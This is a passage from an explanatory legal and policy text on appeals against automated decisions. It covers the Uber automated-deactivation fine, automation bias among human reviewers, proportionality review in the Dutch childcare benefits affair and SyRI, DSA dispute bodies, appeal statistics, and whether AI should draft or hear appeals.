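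The Dutch authority found that Uber had broken the ban on solely automated decisions with significant effects, because no human took part and drivers lost their income from the platform while their accounts were closed. It also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* adds that Uber has since stopped the violations.

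Uber called the fine disproportionate and said its policies include human review and a way for drivers to dispute a suspension. It said fraud suspensions were usually brief, and that it never permanently closed an account on suspicion of fraud without human review. It also denied ever automating permanent deactivations, including those for low ratings. According to Uber, 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts in 2021 because of low ratings.

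The dispute over permanent deactivations is factual, and Uber's records should help settle it. Uber's answer on temporary suspensions is weaker, because even a short suspension costs a driver a few days' income, and a review that starts afterwards does not put a human into the original decision. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said, "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being". The figure of 126 drivers covers only one year and one kind of deactivation. The authority has not published a total, so it is hard to judge from the number of people affected whether the fine was excessive.

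PPC Land calculates that the fine was about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover of roughly 44.5 billion euros, well below the legal maximum of 4% of worldwide turnover. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling.

The ban on solely automated decisions applies whether or not the software was right. A driver who deliberately took detours was as entitled to a human decision as one who avoided a closed road. But the fine does not compensate either driver, and a human might lawfully have suspended the dishonest one on the same evidence. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action for compensation, in which it may matter more whether a driver would have lost the account anyway.

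### Whether human reviewers follow the software

According to the regulator, nobody looked at the decisions in Uber's case. A case is harder when someone did look and agreed with the software every time. Under the Dutch authority's 2025 draft guidance, reviewers should have the power to overrule an algorithm and use that power when the case calls for it. Experiments show why the formal power to overrule may not be enough.

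*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists graded 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The radiologists could see each scan and were free to disagree with the suggestion. The least experienced graded about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

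Officials may not trust software more than they trust other people. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last group all civil servants. Participants who received a prediction from an algorithm were no more likely to follow it than those who received an equivalent prediction from a human expert. In the second experiment, participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the group of the person being assessed, whether the advice came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants did not show that pattern, but they took part shortly after the childcare benefit scandal, which may have made them more careful.

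The Dutch experiments compared trust in software with trust in an expert, while the radiology study showed how far incorrect advice can mislead a qualified person. An official could trust software and experts equally and still trust both too much. Neither study observed officials handling real benefit appeals, so the size of the effect there remains uncertain. Michigan's review also found many errors in cases that had gone to an investigator, which is consistent with reviewers accepting incorrect advice.

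An appellant can seldom prove what a reviewer was thinking, but she can ask for records of the review. An official who confirmed 200 flags in an hour spent an average of 18 seconds on each file. She should ask what the official could see, whether the software's recommendation appeared before the evidence, and how often anyone in the office overruled the software.

A low rate of overruling can reflect good or bad review, depending on how accurate the model is. If a model is right in 99% of cases, an official who confirms 99% of its results may be doing the job well. In the earlier example, where only 15% of the flags were right, the same rate of agreement would show that the review was failing. An office that wants to defend its reviewers could add files with known errors to their caseload and record how many they catch.

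If the reviewer merely repeated the software's result, the appellant can argue that the decision was automated in substance and that the office owed her the safeguards for automated decisions. She should also ask for a different person to conduct the new review and read her evidence before seeing the software's result. Otherwise the office may correct the breach only formally, by having a second official confirm the same result.

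## Appeals on proportionality: was the measure too severe?

An office can have the power to act, get the facts right and hear the claimant, and still impose a measure that is too harsh. The proportionality ground therefore matters most to people who are partly in the wrong. If the woman in the 900-euro case did earn an undeclared 150 euros a month, she can't expect the office to ignore the wages, but she can object to losing her whole benefit over them.

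### The four-step test

The leading English statement of the test comes from a case about sanctions. In October 2009 the Treasury restricted the access of Bank Mellat, a large Iranian commercial bank, to the UK's financial markets because of its alleged connection with Iran's nuclear programme, according to the UK Supreme Court's *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty’s Treasury (No 2)* (2013). The bank had served two entities involved in the weapons programmes, but the trial judge found that it had not known this and had run its checks conscientiously. The majority in the Supreme Court asked four questions, which UK Human Rights Blog (2013) quotes in full:

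1. Legitimate aim: is the objective important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right?
2. Suitability: is there a rational connection between the measure and the objective?
3. Necessity: could the authority have used a less intrusive measure?
4. Fair balance: given the severity of the consequences, does the measure strike a fair balance between the individual and the community?

A measure has to pass every step of the proportionality test. The bank won because the Treasury could not justify singling it out for a risk that other Iranian banks also posed.

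English courts apply the proportionality test mainly when a measure interferes with a right under the European Convention on Human Rights. Welfare claimants can sometimes meet that condition because the Convention's protection of possessions extends to welfare benefits. The Venice Commission's *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021), written by a body of constitutional experts that advises European states, lists the factors that the European Court of Human Rights weighs in such cases. They include the share of the benefit lost, the person's good faith and the effect on her means of subsistence.

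### The test applied to the 900 euros

Suppose every euro of earnings reduces the benefit by one euro, so the woman should have received 750 euros a month. Paying people only what the law allows is a legitimate aim, and she would gain nothing by disputing it. Full termination is also suitable, because it prevents overpayment. Her case is much stronger on necessity and fair balance.

| Measure | Monthly payment | Suitability | Necessity | Fair balance |
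|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full termination | 0 euros | Ends the overpayment | Fails, because a deduction would end it too | She loses 900 euros over an error of 150 |
| Deduction | 750 euros | Ends the overpayment | Passes, unless a warning would work as well | She receives what the law allows |
| Warning | 900 euros until she declares her wages | Works only if she responds | The mildest measure | Easy on her, but the public overpays 150 euros a month meanwhile |

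The office's best answer is that it also wants to deter people from hiding income. A deduction alone does little to deter them, because a claimant who conceals wages and gets caught ends up with the same monthly payment as one who declares them. But the office could add a penalty of, say, 150 euros to the first month's deduction, which would leave her 600 euros. To justify full termination, it would have to show that such penalties do not work.

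Even then, it would have to show that deterring other people justified taking her rent money. That would depend partly on her conduct, since ending the payment entirely is harder to justify if she misunderstood a form than if she lied for years. If she had earned 1,500 euros a month, she would not have been entitled to anything, so stopping the payment would have been correct.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

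From 2005, working parents in the Netherlands could claim an allowance for part of their childcare costs. The tax authority paid it in advance, based on the parents' estimates and with little checking, and verified the claims later. Parents had to pay the rest of the cost themselves and prove that they had done so. If they could prove only part of it, the authority demanded the whole year's allowance back, even from parents who had acted in good faith. According to the Venice Commission, some families had to repay about 30,000 euros a year for several years.

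Raad van State's *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* (2021), a report by the judicial division of the Dutch Council of State on its own rulings, mentions a parent who could not account for 190 euros and had to repay thousands. According to the report, a family's childcare cost an average of 6,500 euros in 2019, of which the allowance covered 4,700 and the parents paid 1,800. A parent with these costs who could not prove 190 euros of them would still have proved 97%. She would have to repay about 137 euros if the allowance were cut in proportion, but all 4,700 under the "all or nothing" rule.

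Some parents won in the lower courts, but the tax authority appealed to the Council of State, the highest court for these disputes. From 2011, that court accepted the rule. In the first cases it heard, parents could not account for large sums. In one, they could account for only 1,600 of the 60,000 euros they had received. The court kept the rule in later cases where the unexplained sums were much smaller. It gave weight to equal treatment, the fight against fraud and Parliament's refusal to include a general hardship clause. The tax authority also argued that parents would have no financial incentive to pay their own share if that share was all they risked losing.

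Dutch administrative law already prohibited decisions whose harm was disproportionate to their purpose. The Council of State held that the prohibition did not apply to these repayments. Its president, van Ettekoven, later explained that the court had treated the benefits legislation as mandatory, which left no room for proportionality. The Rotterdam district court applied proportionality anyway and wrote to the Council of State about the problem. Judges from both courts discussed the letter in February 2014, but the Rotterdam court never received an answer.

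Papers of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, show that finance officials discussed a milder policy in late 2012. After the Council of State ruled against a parent that December, they decided not to limit repayment to the parent's missing contribution. The court had accepted the tax authority's reading of the law, and the ministry treated the ruling as a reason to keep applying that reading.

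On 23 October 2019 the Council of State changed its approach in two cases. According to the tax news service Nextens, one concerned a mother of five on a minimum income who faced a demand for tens of thousands of euros. The court now held that the tax authority could base the allowance on the costs a parent had actually paid, and had to weigh the consequences for the family. In a case note, Jongkind, a doctoral researcher at Leiden University, describes this as a new interpretation of the repayment provision that allows solutions for individual cases. Parliament had not changed the provision, so the court could have interpreted it this way years earlier. The Council of State admitted this in a 2021 report and apologised. It still considers full repayment appropriate for parents who could not account for any costs.

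### The repayment rule and the risk model

The size of the repayments came from the "all or nothing" rule, not from an algorithm, and a clerk could have applied that rule just as harshly by hand. The affair is still often described as a scandal about a biased algorithm. The tax authority did use a self-learning risk model to select applications for closer checks, with applicants' nationality as one of its indicators, and in 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found this unlawful and discriminatory.

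The Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2020), a letter from the state secretary for finance, lists biased methods of fighting fraud and disproportionate legislation as separate causes. Even if the authority had picked parents at random, a parent would still have had to repay everything because of a 190-euro gap. A parent could also complain of discrimination if the model picked her because of her nationality, even if her papers were perfect and she owed nothing.

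The biased model and the disproportionate rule made each other worse, because the model influenced which families the rule affected. They still need different remedies. Removing the model's bias would have spread the excessive demands more evenly without reducing any of them. A proportionate rule would have reduced the demands, but the model would still have put foreign parents under more suspicion. An appellant with both complaints should therefore plead them separately.

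### The Harderwijk ruling

Until 2022, Dutch courts generally asked only whether an authority could reasonably have reached its decision. They already fully reviewed whether punitive decisions were proportionate, according to VNG's *Factsheet evenredigheidstoets* (2023), a guide from the association of Dutch municipalities. Law & More's *Proportionality review in Dutch administrative law* says that people challenging other measures usually lost, even when their personal situation was serious.

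On 2 February 2022 the Council of State abandoned that approach in a case from Harderwijk. The mayor had closed a family's rented home under the Opium Act, which lets mayors close premises because of drugs. The court held that the mayor had paid too little attention to the interests of the tenant and his family. Dutch courts can now examine whether a measure is suitable, necessary and balanced, and they look more closely when it has severe consequences or affects fundamental rights.

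This helps people who lose a benefit, because an office can call a stopped payment a correction rather than a punishment, and under the old approach courts reviewed corrections leniently. The new framework applies to decisions in which the authority has discretion, as van Zanten (2022) notes in a commentary on the ruling. If a statute requires the office to stop the whole payment, a claimant must first persuade the court to read some discretion into it, as the mothers did in 2019, or rely on a human right that overrides the statute.

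### Challenging one measure or the whole system

The parents' appeals all concerned particular sums of money. In the 2020 case about SyRI, the Dutch tool for detecting welfare fraud, a group of civil society organisations, a trade union and two authors asked a court to stop a whole system. SyRI linked data from many public bodies to pick out people for investigation.

The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) found no fault with the legislation's aim. The court accepted that there was a pressing need to combat social security fraud, which cost the state at least 153 million euros. The claimants argued that SyRI's projects had produced no results, but the court did not require proof in advance that the system worked, and it did not object to risk profiles as such.

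SyRI failed the fair balance test, partly because its risk model was secret. The system could also use almost any kind of personal data, and no independent body checked beforehand whether a project justified the intrusion. The authorities had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, and the court could not tell whether the safeguards were enough to prevent bias against poorer residents or immigrants.

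The remedy was broad but did little for any one person. The court declared that the SyRI provisions had no binding effect. It rejected the two authors' claims as inadmissible and refused to order the state to destroy the data. It did not rule on whether anyone's benefit should have stopped.

A claimant challenging a single measure needs evidence about her own situation, such as what she lost and which milder measure would have been enough. Challenging a system requires evidence about its data, safeguards and effects on the population, which is easier for organisations to collect than for individuals. Winning one kind of challenge does not guarantee winning the other. A well-designed fraud model can still trigger a payment stop that is too harsh for one claimant, while an intrusive system may sometimes lead only to a letter with no serious consequences. The woman in the 900-euro case should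 challenge the payment stop first, since a ruling against the model might not restore her payment.

### Why American law is different

American courts have no general power to strike down a measure because it is disproportionate. When Congress lets a federal agency choose the sanction, courts usually accept the agency's choice. In *Butz v. Glover Livestock Commission* (1973), the US Supreme Court held that courts may overturn a sanction only if it has no basis in law or no justification in the facts.

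Several narrower rules partly serve the purpose of proportionality review. One bans arbitrary and capricious decisions, so a court can set a decision aside because the agency ignored an obvious alternative. The woman could argue that nobody considered a deduction, although winning might only get her a new decision with better reasons.

The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits excessive fines. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the government tried to keep all of the $357,144 that a traveller had failed to report when leaving the country, and the Supreme Court held that this was grossly disproportionate to the offence. *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019) applied the prohibition to the states. The prohibition covers only punishments, so Patti Jo Cahoo, the Michigan claimant, could have used it against her fraud penalty, but probably not against the demand that she repay the benefits.

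Some statutes contain their own hardship rules. Under the Social Security Act, the government may not recover an overpayment of retirement or disability benefits from a person who was not at fault if recovery would defeat the purpose of the benefit or be unfair. A rule like that would have given many Dutch parents a good defence. But Americans have this defence only where legislators have provided it, so protection varies by benefit.

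### Whether reviewers replace policy with their own view

Critics object that proportionality turns judges into policymakers. Legislators or officials may have decided that harsh measures are needed to deter fraud, and a judge who prefers a deduction lacks their expertise and democratic mandate. Fair balance is the part of the test most open to this objection, because judges have no formula for weighing deterrence against the loss of 900 euros of one person's income.

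The UK Supreme Court answered this objection in July 2025, in a case about Eugene Shvidler, a British businessman. The government had sanctioned him for his links to the Russian oligarch Roman Abramovich and to a company in Russia's extractive sector. The trial judge was wrong to ask, in effect, only whether the government's view was reasonable. A court must decide for itself whether a measure is proportionate, because a disproportionate interference with a Convention right is unlawful. But the government still chooses the measure, and the court gives the government's view more weight in fields where the government has greater expertise or democratic responsibility, such as foreign policy.

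The majority upheld the sanctions, and Lord Leggatt dissented. Public Law for Everyone's *The Supreme Court’s judgment in Shvidler* (2025) describes a sharp division among the judges about their proper role. A test that gives the government this much freedom may offer little protection, which is the opposite of what the critics fear.

The reply to the critics is convincing on necessity, because a court that rejects full termination leaves the office free to choose a deduction, a penalty or both. It is less convincing on fair balance, where judges must make a value judgement. But as with findings of fact, they have less reason to defer when no official has looked at the claimant's case.

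The benefits office might borrow an argument from the Shvidler case, in which the Court of Appeal judged the sanctions on one man partly by the combined effect of all the sanctions against Russia, since no individual's sanctions would achieve much alone. By the same logic, each stopped benefit would help deter fraud. But the office can correct one woman's payment without stopping anyone else's, so it needs this argument only if it wants to use her case to deter others.

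### Whether software can grade severity

The harshness of the Dutch rule was a legal choice, not a technical requirement. The calculation that turns 4,700 euros into 137 takes one line of code, and software can easily apply a graduated scale. It could deduct undeclared wages from the next payment, add a small penalty for a second offence and reserve termination for larger sums.

A risk score is a poor basis for deciding how severe a penalty should be. SyRI gave points for each indicator, with more points for rarer ones, and flagged people whose total passed a threshold. The total was meant to show how likely it was that something was wrong, not how serious the problem was. An office that set penalties by such a score could punish a harmless but unusual claimant more severely than an ordinary fraudster.

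A fixed scale also covers only the facts its designers included. A fair balance may depend on an eviction notice or a sick child, which a wage register does not show. Before the benefits law passed, the Council of State's advisory division warned the Dutch government that a process that large needed a hardship clause to avoid unfair results. An office that automates its penalties therefore has to ask people about their circumstances and give someone the power to depart from the scale.

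Current AI systems can read a claimant's letter, compare her circumstances with earlier cases and recommend a milder measure. That could help an official with hundreds of files, but the official must still exercise discretion where the law requires it. The recommendation would also depend on the cases used to train the system. A model trained on the Council of State's rulings from 2011 to 2019 could have learned that a gap of 190 euros justifies taking back a whole year's allowance.

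## Who hears the appeal, and how often appeals succeed

An appeal usually starts with the decision-maker. It can then go to an independent body, such as a tribunal, and finally to a court. Each step is more independent but slower, and often costs more. Reviewers also differ in what they can see and in whether they can change the software as well as the decision.

### What each reviewer can see and do

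An internal reviewer at the social security office has better access than any outsider, and could open the woman's file, see which details the program matched and restore her 900 euros the same day. But the reviewer works for the office whose decision the woman is challenging, and may have to clear a set number of cases a week. A reviewer who notices that the program confuses people with similar names can report the fault, but usually has no authority to make the engineers fix it.

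Tribunals are independent of the office that made the decision, and many conduct merits review. In the UK, a tribunal hearing a benefit appeal can take evidence from the claimant, consider new documents and replace the department's decision with its own. But it relies on what the two sides submit, so it may never learn that a model flagged the claim. Its ruling decides one person's entitlement and does not require the department to fix the program.

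Some appeals go to independent review automatically. Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance plans that provide Medicare, the US government's health cover for older and disabled people. If such a plan rejects an appeal against its refusal to cover treatment, the case goes to an independent reviewer without the patient having to ask, according to *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), an analysis by the American health policy organisation KFF. Federal inspectors have suggested that the prospect of independent review may make the plans check their refusals more carefully at the first appeal.

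Courts have the widest powers over automated systems. They can order a decision-maker to hand over records, as McMahon did in the humanities case, and they can declare the rules behind a program unlawful, as the court in The Hague did with SyRI. In an individual case, though, a court that reviews only legality will often send the decision back to the decision-maker.

In the UK, a senior tribunal hears judicial reviews of immigration decisions, and few of them reach a full hearing. Between April and June 2026, the tribunal's judges ruled on about 1,200 applications and initially let 14% proceed to a full hearing, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026). They decided 34 full hearings in the same quarter, and the person challenging the government won 47% of them.

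### Complaints under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates how online platforms moderate content and sets out all three levels of appeal. Article 20, reproduced in *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* by the compliance company Prighter, covers the internal level. Users have at least six months to complain free of charge about a decision to remove or hide their content, suspend their account or stop them earning money from their posts. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform left it up.

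The platform must reverse its decision without undue delay if the complaint gives it sufficient grounds. Those grounds include evidence that the user's conduct "does not warrant the measure taken", so a user can argue that the penalty was disproportionate as well as that they broke no rule. The platform must give reasons for its answer and tell the user where they can take the complaint next.

Under Article 21, the user can choose any dispute settlement body that a national regulator has certified for that kind of dispute. A body qualifies only if it is independent of platforms and users, has relevant expertise and does not link its members' pay to the outcome. It charges users nothing or a nominal fee. *Out-of-court dispute settlement body*, a guide from the Czech regulator CTU, gives a time limit of 90 days, or 180 for complex cases. The body's decision does not bind the platform, and the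 user can go to court at any stage.

Users choose the body and platforms pay most of its costs, so a body could be tempted to favour users to attract more cases. The DSA limits this temptation by capping fees at the body's costs.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes how one of these bodies handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube. Its staff first check that the dispute is within their remit, then ask the platform for the content. If the dispute is over a suspended account, they ask for the last post that supposedly broke the rules. They compare this material with the platform's policies, taking human rights into account, and do not inspect the moderation software.

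The procedure worked for a TikTok user in Romania whose account the company had suspended for hate speech. The user complained in March 2025, and TikTok supplied the post in May. Reviewers found that it did not degrade anyone from a protected group, and recommended restoring the post and removing the strike from the account. TikTok did both. In another case, Facebook had removed a Czech photographer's artistic nude. Reviewers recommended restoring it for adults only, and Facebook's owner, Meta, did so about three months after the complaint.

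Appeals Centre Europe received more than 5,000 account disputes within its remit, but by the end of March 2026 platforms had supplied the content in fewer than 150. When a platform sends nothing within 30 days, the body can issue a default decision for the user without having seen the content, but the account stays closed if the platform ignores the decision.

Compliance varies widely between companies. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues report figures from User Rights, a German dispute body that employs two of them. Complainants got what they wanted in 69% of its TikTok cases and 53% of its LinkedIn cases, but in fewer than 7% of its cases against Meta's platforms. A user with a strong case against Meta may therefore need to go to court, where a judge can issue a binding order. In *EU DSA dispute settlement study includes focus on platform data and enforcement*,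 Tar (2026) reported for the news service MLex that the European Commission is studying the dispute bodies' access to platform data and whether users can enforce results across borders.

### How many people appeal, and how many win

The most complete recent figures come from Medicare Advantage. In 2024, plans decided 52.8 million requests to approve coverage before treatment, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). They refused 4.1 million of these requests wholly or partly. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at least in part. That is about 470,000 appeals and 380,000 successes, leaving more than 3.6 million refusals that nobody appealed.

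For 2025, KFF found a success rate of 67% for appeals. The newer figure covers only the six largest insurers and leaves out urgent requests, so the change from the earlier figure does not show that insurers became stricter. Insurers did not have to publish the number of appeals behind their percentages. Neither year's figures separate automated refusals from those a person made.

Platforms handle far more appeals. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the largest platforms' reports for the second half of 2025. The platforms reported outcomes for 45.3 million internal complaints and reversed their original decision, at least partly, in 39.1% of them. The rate ranged from 9.6% at YouTube to 93.5% at the online shop SHEIN. Google Search reported another 17.8 million complaints but no outcomes. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation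 decisions* (2026) covers a longer period, in which users appealed 165 million moderation decisions and platforms reversed 30% of them.

Few users go on to a dispute body. Maynard counted 14,989 such disputes in the same half-year, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints. The bodies decided 7,770 of them, 85.5% against the platform. That percentage combines default decisions with cases that someone reviewed. At Appeals Centre Europe, users won 88% of roughly 10,300 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026, but only 59% of the 2,907 in which reviewers saw the content. Users won about 35% of the small group of account suspensions that reviewers could examine.

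Success rates for challenges to the UK's Personal Independence Payment (PIP) decisions differ between levels of appeal. Claimants of PIP, a benefit for people with a disability or long-term illness, must first ask the department to reconsider. In the quarter to April 2026, it changed the award in 26% of reconsiderations, according to *PIP assessments continue to get tougher*, an article on the advice site Benefits and Work. Claimants who went on to a tribunal hearing between April and June won 67% of the time. Officials normally decide PIP claims after a health assessment, so these figures don't measure the accuracy of software.

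The 67% leaves out people who gave up earlier and people who won without a hearing. *Personal Independence Payment official statistics to April 2026* reports that 34% of claimants who had a first decision reconsidered by the department then appealed. In 19% of those appeals, the department changed its decision in the claimant's favour before the hearing. Tribunals overturned only 3% of all first decisions at a hearing.

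| Type of appeal | Period | What the percentage counts | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, all insurers | 2024 | Appeals against refusals | 80.7% | KFF |
| Medicare Advantage, six largest insurers | 2025 | Appeals against non-urgent refusals | 67% | KFF |
| Platforms' internal complaints | July to December 2025 | 45.3 million complaints with a known outcome | 39.1% | Maynard |
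| Platform disputes at an independent body | April 2025 to March 2026 | 2,907 decisions in which reviewers saw the content | 59% | Appeals Centre Europe |
| PIP, internal reconsideration | Quarter to April 2026 | Completed reconsiderations | 26% | Benefits and Work |
| PIP, tribunal | April to June 2026 | Appeals decided at a hearing | 67% | *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* |

### Why a success rate is not an error rate

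People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the success rate of appeals can be much higher than the error rate across all decisions. For example, an office might make 10,000 decisions, of which 1,000 are wrong. Of the people with wrong decisions, 200 appeal and 180 win. Another 50 people appeal against correct decisions and lose. The success rate is 180 out of 250, or 72%, although only 10% of the decisions were wrong.

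A much worse system could have the same success rate. If 4,000 of the 10,000 decisions were wrong instead of 1,000, but the same 250 people appealed, the success rate would still be 72%, and the office could not tell from its appeals how many mistakes it had made.

Appeal figures do set limits on the answer. If *a* is the share of refusals that people appeal and *s* is the share of appeals that succeed, and reviewers always get appeals right, then:

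lowest possible share of wrong refusals = *a* × *s*

highest possible share of wrong refusals = 1 − *a* × (1 − *s*)

The lowest figure holds if every refusal nobody appealed was right, and the highest if all of them were wrong. For Medicare Advantage in 2024, *a* is 0.115 and *s* is 0.807, so between 9.3% and 97.8% of refusals were wrong, a range so wide that it is almost useless. Even the lower limit may overstate the insurers' mistakes. KFF notes that some appeals may succeed only because the doctor adds a document missing from the original request.

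People may not appeal a wrong decision because they don't know they can, are too ill, or think the sum is too small. When Michigan reviewed fraud findings against people who had not appealed, the agency reversed 70% of the findings. An office therefore can't treat a lack of appeals as proof that its decisions were right.

Appeals also miss errors in people's favor, since people seldom appeal when an office pays them too much. The DSA partly avoids this problem because it lets users challenge a platform's decision to leave a post up. Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with the platform in 63% of the leave-up decisions it reviewed. But campaign groups submitted many of these cases and chose which posts to dispute, so the 63% is not an error rate for moderation either.

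### Whether appeals improve systems

Supporters of individual appeals say they provide information as well as a remedy. Eder and colleagues argue that reasoned decisions show platforms where they apply a policy inconsistently or set an automated threshold badly. Fees give platforms another reason to correct these faults, because fewer bad decisions should mean fewer disputes to pay for.

Organisations can make patterns of moderation errors easier to see by filing many appeals together. The Slovak association digiQ sent Appeals Centre Europe posts, mostly in Slovak, that attacked Roma, migrants and other groups. Reviewers found that 84% of the posts they saw broke the platform's hate speech rules. Many had escaped automated filters or had not been assessed, which suggests a weakness in moderating Slovak that a single complaint would not have revealed.

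Critics reply that this makes the people a system has harmed do unpaid quality control. Those people have to notice the error, collect evidence and wait, while the decision-maker can correct one file and leave the fault in place. The digiQ cases partly support the critics. With two other organisations, digiQ obtained more than 1,000 decisions, but Appeals Centre Europe knew of only a handful that platforms had carried out. In Australia, hundreds of tribunal rulings against individual debts did not end Robodebt.

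Audits can find errors that nobody reports. Suppose an auditor checked a random sample of 1,000 Medicare Advantage refusals that nobody had appealed and found that 200 were wrong. Applying that 20% to all such refusals and adding the successful appeals would give an estimate that about 27% of all refusals were wrong. Without the audit, the share could be anywhere from 9% to 98%. Audits can also explain why people do not appeal. KPMG's *2024 DSA audit reports benchmark* found that 43% of the platform audits it compared gave a negative opinion on the platform's duty to tell people who report content what it decided and how to challenge the decision.

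Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes that American judges defer to agencies that have audited their AI for quality, fairness and accuracy against set standards. One evaluation could support many decisions, so oversight would cost less per case. The danger for an appellant is that the system's good average performance would count against her even if the register had listed someone else's wages as hers.

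Audits are therefore better for estimating how often a system fails, and appeals are better for correcting the decision in one person's case. Neither helps other people with the same problem unless the decision-maker acts on what it learns. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues for an impartial second look with published timelines and remedies that "fix both outcomes and rules". In the 900-euro case, a reviewer who found that the program ignored social security numbers would restore the woman's payment and have the office correct the program. The office would then search for everyone the program had confused with somebody else, without waiting for them to appeal.

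### When AI writes the appeals

AI makes it much easier to write an appeal. A claimant can photograph a refusal letter and have a program draft a reply in minutes. This helps people who can't afford a lawyer or who write the official language badly. But reviewers may also receive more appeals than they can read, including weak ones that people file to gain time.

The clearest evidence of such a surge comes from other fields. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) reports that the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before. The trade press linked the increase to AI drafting. Researchers who adopted language models produced between 23.7% and 89.3% more preprints, depending on their field and background. About one in twenty papers accepted at two major computing conferences in 2025 contained at least two references that AI had probably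 invented. A reviewer who has to check whether each cited ruling exists will need longer for every appeal, even if the number of appeals stays the same.

UK tribunals received 46,000 benefit appeals between April and June 2026, 55% more than a year earlier, and closed 31,000. The number of open cases reached 129,000, and the average case took 37 weeks. *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* gives no cause for the rise, so the figures don't prove that AI-drafted appeals are responsible, and a change in the number of refusals could also explain it. The figures show how quickly a backlog grows when tribunals receive more appeals than judges can close.

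Naito expresses the limit as *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, where *V* is the number of submissions, *L* is the time each needs and *C* is the reviewers' available time. If the workload grows by a steady percentage each year while staff numbers grow by a fixed amount, the workload eventually exceeds what the staff can handle. If the workload grows 30% a year and there is no further hiring, doubling the staff delays that point by only 2.6 years.

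Naito proposes capping the work that enters review. A program would score each submission on features it can count, such as pages and references, without judging the content. Submissions over the cap could still get in, but their authors might have to wait longer. In simulations, this delayed overload by a median of three years compared with adding reviewers alone. The result depends on assumed growth rates, and the advantage disappeared in most simulations if the effect on workload wore off within about six years.

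The cap suits patents better than benefits. An inventor can file any number of applications, but a claimant can appeal only if an office has decided against her. Her appeal may also be long because she is seriously ill and has more medical records to send. If the cap makes her wait longer for that reason, it harms the people with the most at stake.

Platforms already penalise people who misuse complaints. In the second half of 2025 they imposed about 1.65 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints", according to Maynard, and YouTube accounted for 1.52 million of them. Suspensions can deter spam, but they are risky if the same company decides which complaints are unfounded and its software makes mistakes. Benefits offices and insurers control how many adverse decisions they make, so they can do better by fixing the rule behind repeated successful appeals, deciding identical cases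 together and asking for missing documents before refusing a claim.

An increase in appeals may also reveal existing errors. If AI drafting led people to appeal 50% of Medicare Advantage refusals rather than 11.5%, insurers would face about two million appeals a year instead of 470,000. Some would be weak, but many might come from patients who should have received treatment the first time.

### Whether AI may hear appeals

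If people use software to write many of the appeals, decision-makers will want to use software to read them. The DSA leaves some room for this. Article 20(6) requires platforms to decide complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not solely by automated means. An article on Verfassungsblog (2024) argues that this wording lets staff supervise the process at a high level instead of examining every complaint. On that reading, software could answer most complaints while employees checked samples and handled difficult cases.

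On the opposing reading, a complaint that no person looked at was answered solely by automated means, even if staff are involved elsewhere. Data protection law supports this reading in serious cases. When a user can invoke Article 22(3) of the GDPR, for example because an automated account closure cuts off their income, the company must let them obtain human intervention in their own case. Supervising the system as a whole would not satisfy that right.

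The cost of human review is a weaker argument for using AI than it first appears. Spending one minute on each of the 45.3 million internal complaints would take about 755,000 hours, or about 730 full-time employees for half a year. At ten minutes each, it would take about 7,300 employees. That is expensive, but the platforms include some of the world's richest companies. The argument for AI review is stronger at a tribunal with 129,000 open cases, where claimants already wait most of a year and a quick, accurate answer would help them.

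Accuracy may not remain the main objection to AI reviewers. Current AI can read a long file in seconds without getting tired. But a reviewer is useful only if it can catch the original mistake. If the same model, or one trained on the same records, reviews the appeal, it may repeat the error with a better explanation. Naito adds that someone still has to check an AI that checks another AI, at least where a person remains accountable for the result. Independence is also a problem when the decision-maker chooses the model, writes its instructions and can change both.

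People may also want someone to listen to them. Research that Abiri cites found that people accept unfavourable decisions more readily if the authority explains itself and gives them a voice. An AI system might do both more patiently than an overworked official, so this argument does not rule out using one. But a claimant can reasonably object if the system that hears her has no power to make an exception.

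If an AI reviewer wrongly rejects the woman's appeal, she may lose her home, whereas if it wrongly restores her payment, the office loses some money and can look at the case again. An office could therefore let software grant clear appeals at once, such as those where the social security numbers do not match, and send every proposed rejection to a person. It should also regularly test a random sample of both grants and rejections.

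## Whether filing an appeal pauses the decision automatically

In some legal systems, an appeal pauses the decision by default (this is called suspensive effect), and an authority that wants to act sooner needs a special reason. In others, the decision applies at once and the appellant has to ask for a pause.

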